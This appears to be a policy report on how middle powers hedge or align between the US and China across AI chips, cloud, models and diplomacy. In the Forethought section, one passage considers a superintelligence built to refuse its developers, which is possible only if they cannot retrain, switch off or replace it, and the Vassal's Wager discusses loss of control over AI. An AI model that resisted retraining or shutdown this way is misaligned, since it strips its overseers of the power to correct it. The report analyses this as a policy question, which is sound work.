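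The Netherlands, the EU and Kazakhstan did not sign. Without the Netherlands, the new group lacks ASML, but it includes both Gulf members of Pax Silica, which suggests that capital and political closeness matter at least as much as a position in chip-making.

The Philippines is an example of how much harder it is to reach a binding agreement than to sign a declaration. It signed the Pax Silica declaration in April and offered about 1,600 hectares in New Clark City, north of Manila, for factories that would process minerals and make high-tech components. In May the head of the state agency developing the site said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for its personnel, and that the Philippines had refused. The American official in charge of Pax Silica denied seeking immunity.

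The Philippines chose not to sign the Pax Silica legal framework at November's ASEAN summit, but officials still hoped to finish it by year's end. They expected it to include a clause preserving Philippine sovereignty and ruling out immunity for foreign staff, according to Head Topics' *Philippines says Pax Silica deal not to be signed at ASEAN Summit* (2026).

### Chinese models abroad

Governments have less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download, than over chips. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, and American developers for just under 16%. These figures measure worldwide interest, not how many people use a model in a given country, since one download may serve a single hobbyist or a whole ministry.

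Estimates that Microsoft published in January 2026 put DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Microsoft also estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. The estimates cover only DeepSeek, which competes with Microsoft, and they miss copies that organisations run privately.

The leading American companies do not offer their chatbots in Belarus, Cuba or Russia, so users there turned to DeepSeek partly because they had few alternatives. Their figures are not necessarily a sign of political loyalty, even though all three countries are founders of WAICO. The African figures are better evidence of preference, and DeepSeek's low price is a likely reason for them.

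Most government restrictions on DeepSeek apply to its own app, which sends data to China. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app in January 2025. Taiwan and Australia barred it from government systems soon afterwards. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads in February and allowed them again in April, once the company had changed its data practices. None of these measures stopped local companies from running DeepSeek's published model on their own computers.

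India treated DeepSeek's app and its model differently from the start. Its finance ministry told staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices, while its technology minister said India would host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers. Local hosting removes most of the risk that data will reach China, but not the risk of hidden flaws or political bias in the model.

Some American partners have gone further and built their own models on Chinese ones. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its Southeast Asian model built on Alibaba's Qwen, having previously used models from Meta and Google. Two months earlier, G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi had released K2 Think, a reasoning model also based on Qwen, although G42 had given up Chinese hardware to satisfy Washington.

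This option may become less dependable. The Indian Express reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some leading Chinese models.

### Alignments by layer

In the table, a state "aligns" if it has accepted one power's terms or joined that power's main AI grouping, and "hedges" if it keeps ties with both powers. It "builds" if it supports its own version, even with foreign parts, and "buys" if it uses foreign products without any known political concession.

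| State | Chips | Cloud and data centres | Models | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Aligns with US through its own export controls | Buys American | Builds | Aligns with US |
| South Korea | Hedges: follows US rules but keeps factories in China | Builds with Nvidia chips | Builds | Aligns with US |
| Britain | Buys American | Buys American | Buys American | Aligns with US |
| France | Buys American | Builds with Nvidia chips | Builds | Neither: at first opposed EU entry to Pax Silica |
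| UAE | Aligns with US: G42 gave up Chinese hardware | Builds with American partners | Builds, partly on a Chinese model | Aligns with US |
| Saudi Arabia | Aligns with US in part: Humain rejects Huawei | Buys American and Chinese | Hedges: own, American and Chinese models | Leans towards US without signing Pax Silica |
| India | Buys American and builds factories for less advanced chips | Buys American | Builds, and accepts locally hosted Chinese models | Aligns with US |
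| Singapore | Buys American | Buys American and Chinese | Hedges: builds on American and Chinese models | Aligns with US |
| Kazakhstan | Buys American under licence | Buys mainly American | Builds on American models | Hedges: belongs to both groupings |
| Brazil | Buys American | Buys American and Chinese | Builds | Joined the Chinese-led grouping |

The chip column is the strongest evidence and the diplomacy column the weakest, because a non-binding declaration commits its signatories to almost nothing. None of the ten states relies mainly on Chinese AI chips, and even Brazil, which joined the Chinese-led organisation, buys American ones. Chinese suppliers have had the most success with models, which users can often switch without replacing any hardware.

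### How well the theories fit

Waltz's theory fits worst, because most of the ten states have moved closer to the United States while it led in AI, rather than away from it. Japan, South Korea and France support their own models, which looks like internal balancing. But they train these models on Nvidia chips, so the US government could slow or stop that training.

Walt's theory fits Japan's chip controls better. Japan is close to China, disputes territory with it and relies on American military protection, which explains why it accepted lost sales and possible retaliation. The theory explains the EU's choice less well, because the EU joined an American partnership less than two weeks after an American order had cut off its citizens. European governments may have feared China more than the United States, or they may have thought that signing a non-binding agreement would give them some influence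 in Washington while giving up little.

Schweller's theory of bandwagoning for profit explains the Gulf deals best. China was not threatening the UAE, yet G42 gave up Chinese suppliers and received American investment and chips. The case does not fit the theory perfectly, however, because part of the reward was relief from restrictions that Washington had imposed. The UAE was avoiding a loss as well as seeking a gain.

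Kuik's account of hedging fits the most states, since several combine American chips with Chinese models or cloud services. It fits Singapore and Saudi Arabia well, and Kazakhstan's diplomacy very well. But hedging is supposed to provide insurance, and few of these states have any protection against losing American chips. Kazakhstan's first supercomputer had to wait for an American licence, and WAICO membership would not have supplied the chips.

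If chips matter most, Schweller's theory is the best single guide to what states have done, with Japan and South Korea as the main exceptions. Japan acted largely for security reasons. South Korea complied because American rules applied to its companies' factories, and in return the United States let those companies keep running the factories they already owned.

If Washington sends the August letter and enforces it, Kazakhstan will have to give up something to stay in either group. Schweller would expect Kazakhstan to choose the side that offered more, and Washington can offer more because Kazakhstan needs American chips. If Kazakhstan stayed in both groups and still received the chips, that would be better evidence for hedging than its two signatures are now.

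## The case for siding with one AI power in return for access

The UAE's leading AI company gave up Chinese hardware and received American chips. Some writers want other middle powers to make a similar bargain deliberately, mainly in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. In Schweller's terms, this would be bandwagoning for profit. Most supporters propose siding with the United States, because American companies build the most capable models and many of these countries are already its allies.

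### What each side gains

A country that aligns with the United States can use frontier models without paying to develop them. Few countries could develop one alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. Even Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), which argues for sovereign AI, includes alignment among its recommended strategies. Chatham House thinks alignment can be the most rational choice for a state that faces an acute security threat, has limited technical capacity or is already close to one of the powers.

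Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the leading power needs its allies too. He expects AI to act mainly as a "force multiplier" that makes a country's existing factories, laboratories and armed forces more productive, so the benefit depends on how much of these a country already has. In an invented example, China has 150 units of industrial capacity, the United States has 100 and its allies have 50. On its own, the United States would need AI that made each unit 1.5 times as productive as China's to match China's total output. With its allies' capacity included, it would only need AI as good as China's.

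Allies can also supply chip-making equipment, industrial data, energy and diplomatic support. But the United States may not always need these from them, since advanced AI could help it expand its own industry. Leicht accepts that this might happen, though he doubts Washington would want to rely on it during a close race with China. He advises middle powers to negotiate early because he expects the terms to get worse as AI becomes more important.

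### Compute for access

Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that countries will not always be able to buy the best AI on the open market, though many assume they will. Selling one more copy of an office program costs the seller almost nothing, but every answer from an AI model uses chips that could have served another customer, and frontier developers are already short of chips. They also have reason to turn away customers who might misuse a model or train a cheap imitation on its answers. Once the US government controls who gets a model, it may use that control to win concessions on trade or defence.

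Leicht proposes a deal he calls "compute for access". The host country first offers an AI company a data centre site with about a gigawatt of power and promises to have it running within one to two years. Speed is the main attraction, because a company has little reason to build abroad if it must wait four years. The host might relax some planning rules or subsidise the electricity, and American technology companies would ideally pay for the construction.

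In return, the company guarantees the host access parity in writing, which means it must offer any model it sells in the United States in the host country on the same terms. If the company breaks this promise, the host can withhold electricity, leaving the company with an expensive data center it cannot run.

The contract also gives the company a reason to lobby the US government on the host's behalf. If the government planned to restrict foreign access, the company would risk breaking its contract and losing a gigawatt of compute. It could ask for an exemption for the host, probably with support from Nvidia and other firms that had invested in the site. Leicht therefore prefers contracts with companies to agreements with the US government, which could reopen an agreement over an unrelated dispute.

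The lobbying matters more than the threat to withhold power, because a company cannot lawfully supply a model that an export control forbids, even if its contract requires it to. Punishing the company would therefore not restore the host's access.

Leicht discussed the June 2026 cut-off in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours while Claude Fable 5 was still unavailable. He called the cut-off a "red herring" because Americans had lost the model too, so Anthropic had not broken access parity. He also thought Washington would rarely have severe security concerns about a model it allowed on the American market. However, the order behind the cut-off barred foreign nationals, and Americans lost the model only as a side effect. Washington had therefore been willing to exclude foreigners alone on security grounds, which is when a host would most need its guarantee.

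### Access for governments and critical infrastructure

Access parity of this kind covers only models on general sale. Governments, banks and power companies may also want restricted models such as Claude Mythos 5. Leicht thinks a data centre would help less with these, because Washington would also have to trust the organisations receiving the model.

He therefore proposes a shared security standard. Companies and agencies in the host country would have to protect their networks, meet general security requirements and satisfy Washington about any ties to China. Those that passed would get the same access as their American counterparts. As an example of the problem, his interviewer, Tom Reed, said that *Wired* had linked the June order partly to Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials accused of having Chinese connections.

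Leicht expects the US government to write most of these standards. A host that wanted restricted models would then have to let Washington influence which suppliers its banks and power companies used.

Even a country with full parity could face higher prices or limited supply, because parity does not determine how much compute the company will reserve for it. Leicht recommends that countries make it easy to switch between models, to limit price rises, and buy from data centres in several places, to reduce the risk of shortages. To prepare for a complete cut-off, he suggests keeping a few secure data centres for national security and a weaker allied model, such as Mistral's, as a fallback. He does not think a country can entirely remove the risk of a cut-off, because running its whole economy on its own models would cost too much in normal times.

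### Forethought's two-stage plan

Compute for access depends on allies still having something to trade. In a 2026 post, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers what would happen if they had nothing left to offer. It assumes that American companies will probably be the first to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that the United States could then overwhelm every other country economically and militarily.

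In the first stage of the plan, middle powers would keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI advances. They would host data centres, use American AI widely enough that companies would lose a lot by cutting them off, and buy large stakes in those companies in return for access. They would also build factories, robots and power supplies, and any with nuclear weapons would make sure they could still retaliate after an attack. The plan depends on having an alternative if Washington refuses access, and the only one the post presents as credible is turning to China.

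Access might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. AI creates most of its value in combination with factories, skilled workers and established businesses, and most of these are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, much of the gain should go to the owners of these other assets. The post does not advise middle powers to build their own frontier models, on the grounds that they would struggle to catch up.

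The post also suggests that allies could later demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. It credits this idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A government that used a kill switch would be attacking the country that supplies its AI and, in many cases, its military protection, so Washington might reasonably doubt that an ally would ever use one.

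The second stage applies if the United States is heading for complete dominance anyway. Middle powers would first ask for a pause in AI development. They would also demand that any superintelligence be built to refuse to help the United States subjugate other countries. The United States could still become far richer than its allies, but it could not use its AI to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. In the optimistic case, Washington would give up little by agreeing, since it has no great wish to control its allies and would gain their cooperation.

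The post raises serious doubts about whether such a promise could bind anyone. For the promise to be binding, the United States would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it with a more obedient one or destroy the data centres running it. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to a machine, which Americans might well consider insane. The post describes a gradual transfer of control as more realistic, with no clear point at which it would become irreversible.

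Verification would be just as hard. Besides examining how a company trained the model, foreign inspectors would need to know whether people and other AI systems could together overpower it, which the post compares to predicting "who would win this civil war".

Timing is also a problem, because middle powers would be asking for the largest concession when they had the least to offer. The post therefore recommends that they start now with smaller demands. They could ask to see the rules that govern how AI systems in the US government behave, and argue that military AI should obey international law.

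### Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) takes a much bleaker view of siding with one power, which it calls the "Vassal's Wager". It argues that if countries fail to prevent a race to superintelligence by agreement, a middle power that joins one side gives up most of its control over its own future. The middle power does well only if its patron wins the race, keeps control of the AI it builds and avoids a devastating war with its rivals. The patron must then respect its ally's sovereignty even though nobody could force it to.

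Because all four conditions must hold, their probabilities multiply. The figures below are invented, and each is the probability that a condition holds if those in the rows above it do.

| Condition | Chance of this condition | Chance that all conditions so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| The powers avoid a major war | 80% | 80% |
| The patron wins the race | 60% | 48% |
| The patron keeps control of its AI | 80% | 38% |
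| The patron respects the ally's sovereignty | 70% | 27% |

The ally has only about a one in four chance of getting what it hoped for, even though each condition is more likely than not to be met. For the ally to have a 50% chance, each condition would need a probability of about 84%.

A neutral country would also suffer from a major war or an AI that nobody controlled, so a low total does not by itself show that alignment is a mistake. Alignment most directly changes how the winner treats the country. Suppose the patron has a 60% chance of winning and would respect its ally's sovereignty 70% of the time, while its rival would do so only 20% of the time. If the world avoids both disasters, the ally has a 50% chance of keeping its sovereignty (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5). Neutrality would be safer only if the winner, whoever it was, respected neutral countries' sovereignty more than half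 the time.

The wager is therefore a better argument against the race than against choosing a side in it. The argument against choosing a side would be stronger if allies' support led their patron to race faster, which could make war or loss of control more likely.

On the last condition, supporters of an American-led race hope that a coalition of democracies will develop superintelligence first and use it to protect liberal democracy, according to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against such a race. But allies that had only obtained access would have no way to enforce this. Forethought's second stage is meant to give them one.

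Leicht would question whether the race will have such a decisive winner. If AI remains a force multiplier, the leading power will still need its allies' industry and so have a reason to treat them well. The paper is less hopeful, even about a future in which AI progress stops before superintelligence. It warns that middle powers would still lose diplomatic leverage if American or Chinese companies automated large parts of their economies. It also expects both superpowers to replace foreign chip suppliers within "a handful of years".

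### The UK–US Technology Prosperity Deal

Leicht thought Britain's technology agreement with the United States was perhaps the closest existing example of what he wanted. The two governments signed it on 18 September 2025, and companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, mostly in AI infrastructure (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*).

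The agreement promised little. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, the American and British governments said they intended to collaborate on AI infrastructure and research, promote exports of chips and models, and have their AI testing institutes work together, but they did not guarantee Britain access to any model. The memorandum is not legally binding, commits neither government to spend money, and takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade deal.

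Washington invoked the trade condition within three months. In December 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said work would resume only when Britain had made "substantial progress" in trade talks, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. American complaints included British food standards, online safety rules and the digital services tax, a 2% charge on the British revenues of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces.

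The two governments tentatively restarted work on nuclear projects in February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported. The AI and quantum computing parts were still stalled, according to a Russian state news agency's summary of the same article (РИА Новости, *СМИ*, 2026). By August Washington was threatening a 100% tariff over the digital services tax, and Britain signalled that it might reconsider the tax (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). In late October Kirkwood still described the revival as partial, with the disputes over tax and online safety unresolved.

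This history supports Leicht's warning about agreements with the US government, but his alternative also has a problem. OpenAI backed out of its planned British data centre without any order from Washington. By Leicht's own account, it cited copyright rules and energy prices. A binding contract might have stopped it from leaving, but a company will sign one only if the site is attractive. Kirkwood adds that the British public largely opposes the data centres on which the deal depends, which would make it harder to deliver a gigawatt in two years.

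Britain never obtained access parity, so its experience does not test it. When Washington cut off foreign users in June 2026, British officials had no guarantee to invoke and could only ask for an exemption, which they did not get. The promised cooperation between testing institutes also did not get the British institute early access to Mythos 5.1.

### Terms for other hosts

Chatham House presents the UAE as aligning from a position of strength, using its money and energy to obtain American investment and access to advanced models. Leicht thinks the UAE had little bargaining power, because Washington was so reluctant to allow the chips to go to Abu Dhabi at all that the UAE could not ask for much more. The chips and the data centre campus are real gains either way, but neither source describes a guarantee that the UAE will get future models at the same time as American customers.

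According to Leicht, Norway came closer to exchanging compute for access. OpenAI's Stargate Norway project had "the beginnings" of such a deal, but the parties negotiated it before guaranteed access seemed urgent. OpenAI has since partly withdrawn, and Microsoft has taken over much of the construction. Leicht said in June 2026 that no existing deal included access parity, though he expected hosts to ask for it when they negotiated larger data centres.

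Chatham House advises countries that align to practise "informed dependence". They should write down what each side owes the other and when either may suspend the arrangement, and keep enough technical staff to evaluate foreign systems and switch suppliers. A country that followed this advice would be partly hedging, and would have to pay for an alternative it hoped not to use.

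## The case for keeping both options open

Supporters of hedging argue that a country gets the best terms when it can switch suppliers. A country that sides with the United States gives up that ability in return for access that may not last. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that picking a side does not guarantee access to the most advanced models in a crisis. If a country can run its hospitals and ministries on a second supplier's model, losing access to the first does less damage, and the first supplier has to offer more to keep its customer.

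### How an alternative changes a deal

Suppose a frontier model is worth 100 a year to a country and costs its American developer 20 a year to supply. (These numbers are invented.) A deal creates a gain of 80, and the price determines how the two sides divide it. If the country has no other model and they split the gain equally, the country pays 60 and keeps 40.

If the country could run a slightly weaker Chinese open-weight model worth 90, and the chips, staff and switching cost 20, that alternative would be worth 70. The country would not accept an American deal that left it with less than 70, so only 10 is left to split. Split evenly, this gives the country 75, and it pays 25. If the open-weight model were far weaker and worth only 40, the alternative would be worth 20 and the American price would rise to 50.

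| Alternative | Its value after costs | Price of the American model | What the country keeps | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Far weaker model | 20 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Slightly weaker model | 70 | 25 | 75 | 5 |

In general, if the American model is worth *V* to the country and costs *c* to supply, and the alternative is worth *d*, an equal split leaves the country with (*V* − *c* + *d*)/2. The country gains 0.5 for each increase of 1 in the alternative's value, even though it buys the American model in all three cases.

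Anything that makes switching harder raises the price. If the country's staff and software come to depend on the American model and switching would cost 30 more, the alternative's value falls from 70 to 40 and the price of the American model rises from 25 to 40. When Washington controls access, part of that price may be a political concession instead of money.

### Hybrid systems and modular sovereignty

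Chatham House recommends a "hybrid AI stack" for countries that hedge. They would buy different parts from different foreign suppliers and build their own only where independence matters most, such as in defence and essential services. Governments would require the systems they buy to work with competing products. They would also set money aside for an emergency replacement and negotiate with a second supplier before they needed one.

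Its main example is Japan, which uses Nvidia chips and American cloud companies, works with domestic firms such as SoftBank, and funds Japanese-language models for government services. Because the chips are all American, Japan is a weak example of hedging between the two powers.

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers control the most important layers of AI and accept dependence in the rest. They would share the expensive parts, such as large training runs and computing centres, while each country controlled its own applications. They would also insist on portability, so that a hospital could move its data and software to another model or cloud without rebuilding everything.

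The plan relies heavily on government purchasing. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, works and services a year, and 0.5% of that would equal all the public money on offer for AI gigafactories. Brookings wants European, Japanese and South Korean governments to commit a fixed share of their spending in fields such as telecommunications and robotics, and to let one another's companies compete for the contracts. Companies could then borrow against guaranteed orders. World Trade Organization rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, so the governments would have to rely partly on exceptions for national security.

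Brookings does not want these countries to threaten to withhold their chip-making tools, because that would invite a confrontation. It thinks Washington might retaliate anyway, for example by attaching conditions to chip licences or using military ties to discourage members. It suggests protections such as stockpiling chips and using software that can move between suppliers.

### Digital swing states

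Anirudh Suri, an Indian technology investor, would openly threaten to change suppliers. In *Digital swing states*, published in Hindustan Times, he suggests that countries such as India, France and Japan build AI capabilities together to make that threat credible. If Washington restricted models or chips, the group could switch to open-weight models or to processors based on RISC-V, an open standard for chip design. It could also require foreign AI companies to build local data centres, share model weights and train local engineers in return for access to the group's customers.

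The threat to switch AI models is more convincing than the threat to switch chips. Even an open chip design has to be made in a factory, and the most advanced factories use equipment that American export rules can cover.

Suri recognises that each member would be tempted to make a separate deal, as countries did over American tariffs. Washington could offer one member better terms than the group could get, and each departure would leave the others with a smaller market to bargain with. He recommends quickly setting up a shared reserve of computing power, which would give members something to lose by leaving.

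### Tran's technological swing states

Tran uses "technological swing states" for countries with considerable technical and political capacity that cannot impose rules on everyone else. Their influence comes from staying flexible between the United States and China. Tran adds a reason specific to AI. Because even developers cannot fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, governments rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules, and a country whose institutions both sides trust can gain influence by providing them.

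Each of Tran's three cases illustrates a different strategy, and South Korea's is "delay and hedging". The country sent more than half of its chip exports to China in 2024 but depends on the United States for technology and security. The American exemptions for Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories gave both companies time to reorganise before making irreversible commitments.

Singapore practises "selective alignment", working with different powers on different subjects. Its strengths are data centres, undersea cables and AI rules, so it can change partners more easily than a country whose companies own chip factories. In 2019 it published a framework for governing AI, which it has since updated and which industry groups have adopted as a template.

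India's strategy is "normative intermediation", which means changing how other countries define the problem. When India hosted the G20 summit in 2023, it moved the discussion from security and precaution towards development. Tran finds similar language in later AI negotiations.

These cases show that countries can keep working with both powers and still influence AI rules. They do not show that threatening to switch won any country better access to chips or models. Tran does not claim to offer a full causal theory or to show that the governments acted deliberately. The paper also includes no case of a country that tried to hedge and failed.

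The South Korean case also has other explanations. Washington may have granted the exemptions to keep an ally's memory chip makers healthy. Tran also counts South Korea's place in the top tier of the Biden administration's chip rule as part of its hedging, but Washington gave that status to close partners.

### Demands for exclusivity

Hedging is harder if one supplier requires its customers to drop the other, as the State Department's draft letter on Pax Silica would. Malaysia has already faced similar pressure. In 2025 it announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) treats the reversal as a demonstration of American leverage.

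In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems and barred them from buying outside services developed with DeepSeek's model, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). A foreign software company that builds on DeepSeek therefore cannot sell the resulting service to those agencies.

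A month later the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing a high risk that the chips would end up in China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that chips for American-owned companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. This gives the five countries a reason to let American firms own their data centres, which would make them more dependent.

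Singapore is on the list even though it belongs to Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration that same month. Washington may be more concerned about particular companies than about Singapore's diplomacy. Singapore-based Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

An expected penalty can raise the American price even if Washington never imposes it. In the earlier example, an expected penalty of 30 for using the Chinese model would reduce the value of that alternative from 70 to 40 and raise the American price from 25 to 40.

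Supporters of hedging can reply that American companies need foreign customers. After the June cut-off, Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, predicted that much of the world would prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin" (Axios, *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026). Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that the United States needs its technology in use around the world to keep its global position. This argument is good for models but weaker for chips, because no Chinese supplier can yet replace Nvidia on a large scale.

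### Security and cost

The US Department of Homeland Security fears that DeepSeek could send sensitive data to China. Hosting the model locally would prevent most such transfers but would not remove hidden flaws, so a government might also keep Chinese models out of defence and critical infrastructure. The government then could not use a Chinese alternative to bargain for the American models those systems need.

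Sharma thinks that dependence gives a supplier more power than spying does. She notes that nobody has publicly confirmed that a state used a Huawei backdoor for espionage, yet removing the equipment has been expensive. The US Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to replace Chinese equipment in rural networks. Approved costs later rose to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years.

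Running products from several countries also requires engineers who can make them work together. Chatham House thinks this approach suits countries such as Singapore and Japan, which have the money and expertise and face no immediate threat to their survival. It adds that using American, Chinese and European suppliers together may make all three suspicious.

A country could keep a second model ready only for services that cannot stop, rather than duplicating everything. In the example, the country is 25 a year better off with the slightly weaker fallback than with the far weaker one, so it could spend up to 25 a year on improving its fallback without ending up worse off. If the American supplier cut it off, the better fallback would also leave it with 70 instead of 20.

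Poorer countries may have to settle for competition between suppliers from the same power. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit to build a national telephone network. According to Sharma, Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power by accepting that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. The split would not have helped if Beijing had told both companies to stop supplying Ethiopia.

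### Could an American ally turn to China?

Forethought's plan relies on allies such as Japan and South Korea threatening to turn to China if Washington refuses them access to American AI. They would then buy Chinese AI and also sell China the chips and chip-making equipment they now supply to the United States. Forethought admits that this is far outside what politicians would now consider, but it thinks their views could change as they come to see what AI means for national security.

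A country's threat to turn to China is credible only if carrying it out would leave the country better off. Suppose Japan valued Chinese AI at 70 and the American military protection it would lose by turning to China at 100. Turning to China would then leave Japan 30 worse off, so Washington could ignore the threat. The same threat would be more believable from India, which has no mutual defence treaty with the United States to lose.

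Allies could make the smaller threat of using Chinese open-weight models for ordinary business while staying in the American alliance. ORF Middle East (2026) considers these models good enough for most business uses, at a fraction of the price of American ones. In the example, if Washington valued keeping a country off Chinese models at 10 a year and helped pay for a deal, there would be 20 to split instead of 10, and the American price would fall from 25 to 20. But this threat would do little to help an ally obtain a restricted model that had no open equivalent.

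### When hedging stops working

Hedging works best when both powers want to sell. AI Frontiers describes a harder case where the United States restricts its best models while China distributes its own widely and cheaply. A middle power would then have to choose between aligning with the United States at greater expense and aligning with China. It could regret choosing China if the restricted American models later became vital to its security.

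China might stop distributing its models so freely. In October 2026 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of some leading models, including those that have at least two trillion parameters and were trained on "important data", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Exports involving open-source AI would face looser rules, such as automatic licences.

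The proposal was still a draft in late November, but companies already had to register exports of the listed technologies, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets the registration as a way for Beijing to collect information before it decides what to license. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Thorbecke thinks Beijing has not yet cut off the supply but is showing that it could.

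Alibaba has already released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Singapore's national AI programme built its Southeast Asian model on an earlier Qwen model, but it cannot build on the full version of the new one.

Washington can also weaken the Chinese alternative by slowing its development. The Commerce Department's November rule limits how much advanced computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model in November but may not do so until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost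 all its overseas computing power. If such delays turned a slightly weaker alternative into a far weaker one, the American price in the example would double from 25 to 50.

Hedging also fails if switching becomes too hard. Sharma thinks most users of Chinese models can still switch, because a ministry could retrain its system on an American model within months. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. But DeepSeek has adopted a data format designed for future Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the day of its release. If Chinese models came to depend on Chinese chips, a country would have to replace its hardware to change models. Brookings expects switching to become harder everywhere as AI moves from offices into factories and infrastructure.

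### Evidence that a threat had worked

The UAE comes closest to showing that a Chinese alternative can improve an American offer. The Emirati AI company G42 had Chinese hardware and investments that it could give up, though only once, in exchange for American chips. But Washington may have been withholding the chips because of those ties, in which case they were an obstacle rather than a source of bargaining power.

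Stronger evidence that a second option gives a country bargaining power would be a supplier improving its written offer after the country showed it could switch, for example by running an essential service on another model for a week. The supplier might cut its price, reserve computing capacity or promise notice before a cut-off. This evidence would also require that a similar country without an alternative did not get the same improvement. Otherwise, falling costs or competition among American companies could explain the better offer. Records of negotiators discussing the alternative would also help.

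Delays to Chinese models would make it possible to test whether the threat to switch to them has been improving American offers. If it has, offers to countries with a usable Chinese fallback should get worse in 2027 compared with offers to countries that never had one.

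## Whether control of chip-making gives real leverage

A second AI supplier is little help to a country that cannot get Nvidia's chips. Nvidia, however, depends on companies in the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Chatham House suggests that middle powers with strong industries concentrate on one segment of the AI supply chain and become indispensable there. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* proposes a two-stage plan in which allies would stop sending AI chips to the United States if it refused to share frontier AI. Both assume that a country hosting a chokepoint can use it to change a great power's decisions. The Netherlands has come closest to testing this, in its negotiations with Washington over ASML, and the results were discouraging.

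### How long substitutes would take

No country has had to replace these suppliers in an emergency, so the best guide is how long similar projects have taken.

ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres by firing a laser at droplets of tin 50,000 times a second. The light source alone has more than 450,000 components, according to Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, and the technology cost tens of billions of dollars to develop. Engineers learn much of the maintenance by doing it, so a rival could not copy the machine from drawings alone. Canon has tried stamping patterns onto wafers instead, but the stamps wear out too quickly.

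China has made the most serious attempt to build a substitute for ASML's EUV machines. *Beyond ASML* (Yadav and Advani, 2026) cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that China had built a prototype. Reuters' sources said Beijing wanted it to make working chips by 2028 but that 2030 was more realistic. A rich country starting from nothing would probably need a decade or more.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine guides it through a vacuum with mirrors, each made of many layers a few nanometres thick. Only Zeiss makes these mirrors. ASML and Zeiss set up a joint EUV programme in 1998, and chips made with the machines reached the mass market around 2019. A newcomer would start out knowing that the method works, but Reuters reported that precision optics remained a major difficulty for the Chinese prototype. Replacing Zeiss would probably take about as long as replacing ASML.

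TSMC took more than four years to reproduce its own process abroad, from announcing its first Arizona factory in May 2020 to starting volume production there in late 2024. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but moving a design to another manufacturer's process typically takes a year or two, and neither company could fill all of TSMC's orders. Replacing most of TSMC's output would probably take at least five years.

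South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make high-bandwidth memory, but so does Micron, an American company. Makers must stack thin memory chips, sometimes a dozen or more, connect them vertically and keep the stack from overheating. Even Samsung reportedly won Nvidia's approval for its twelve-layer version only about a year after SK Hynix began mass-producing one. Building capacity takes longer. Micron broke ground on a memory factory in Idaho in 2022 and expected its first wafers in 2027, so replacing the South Korean supply would take roughly five years.

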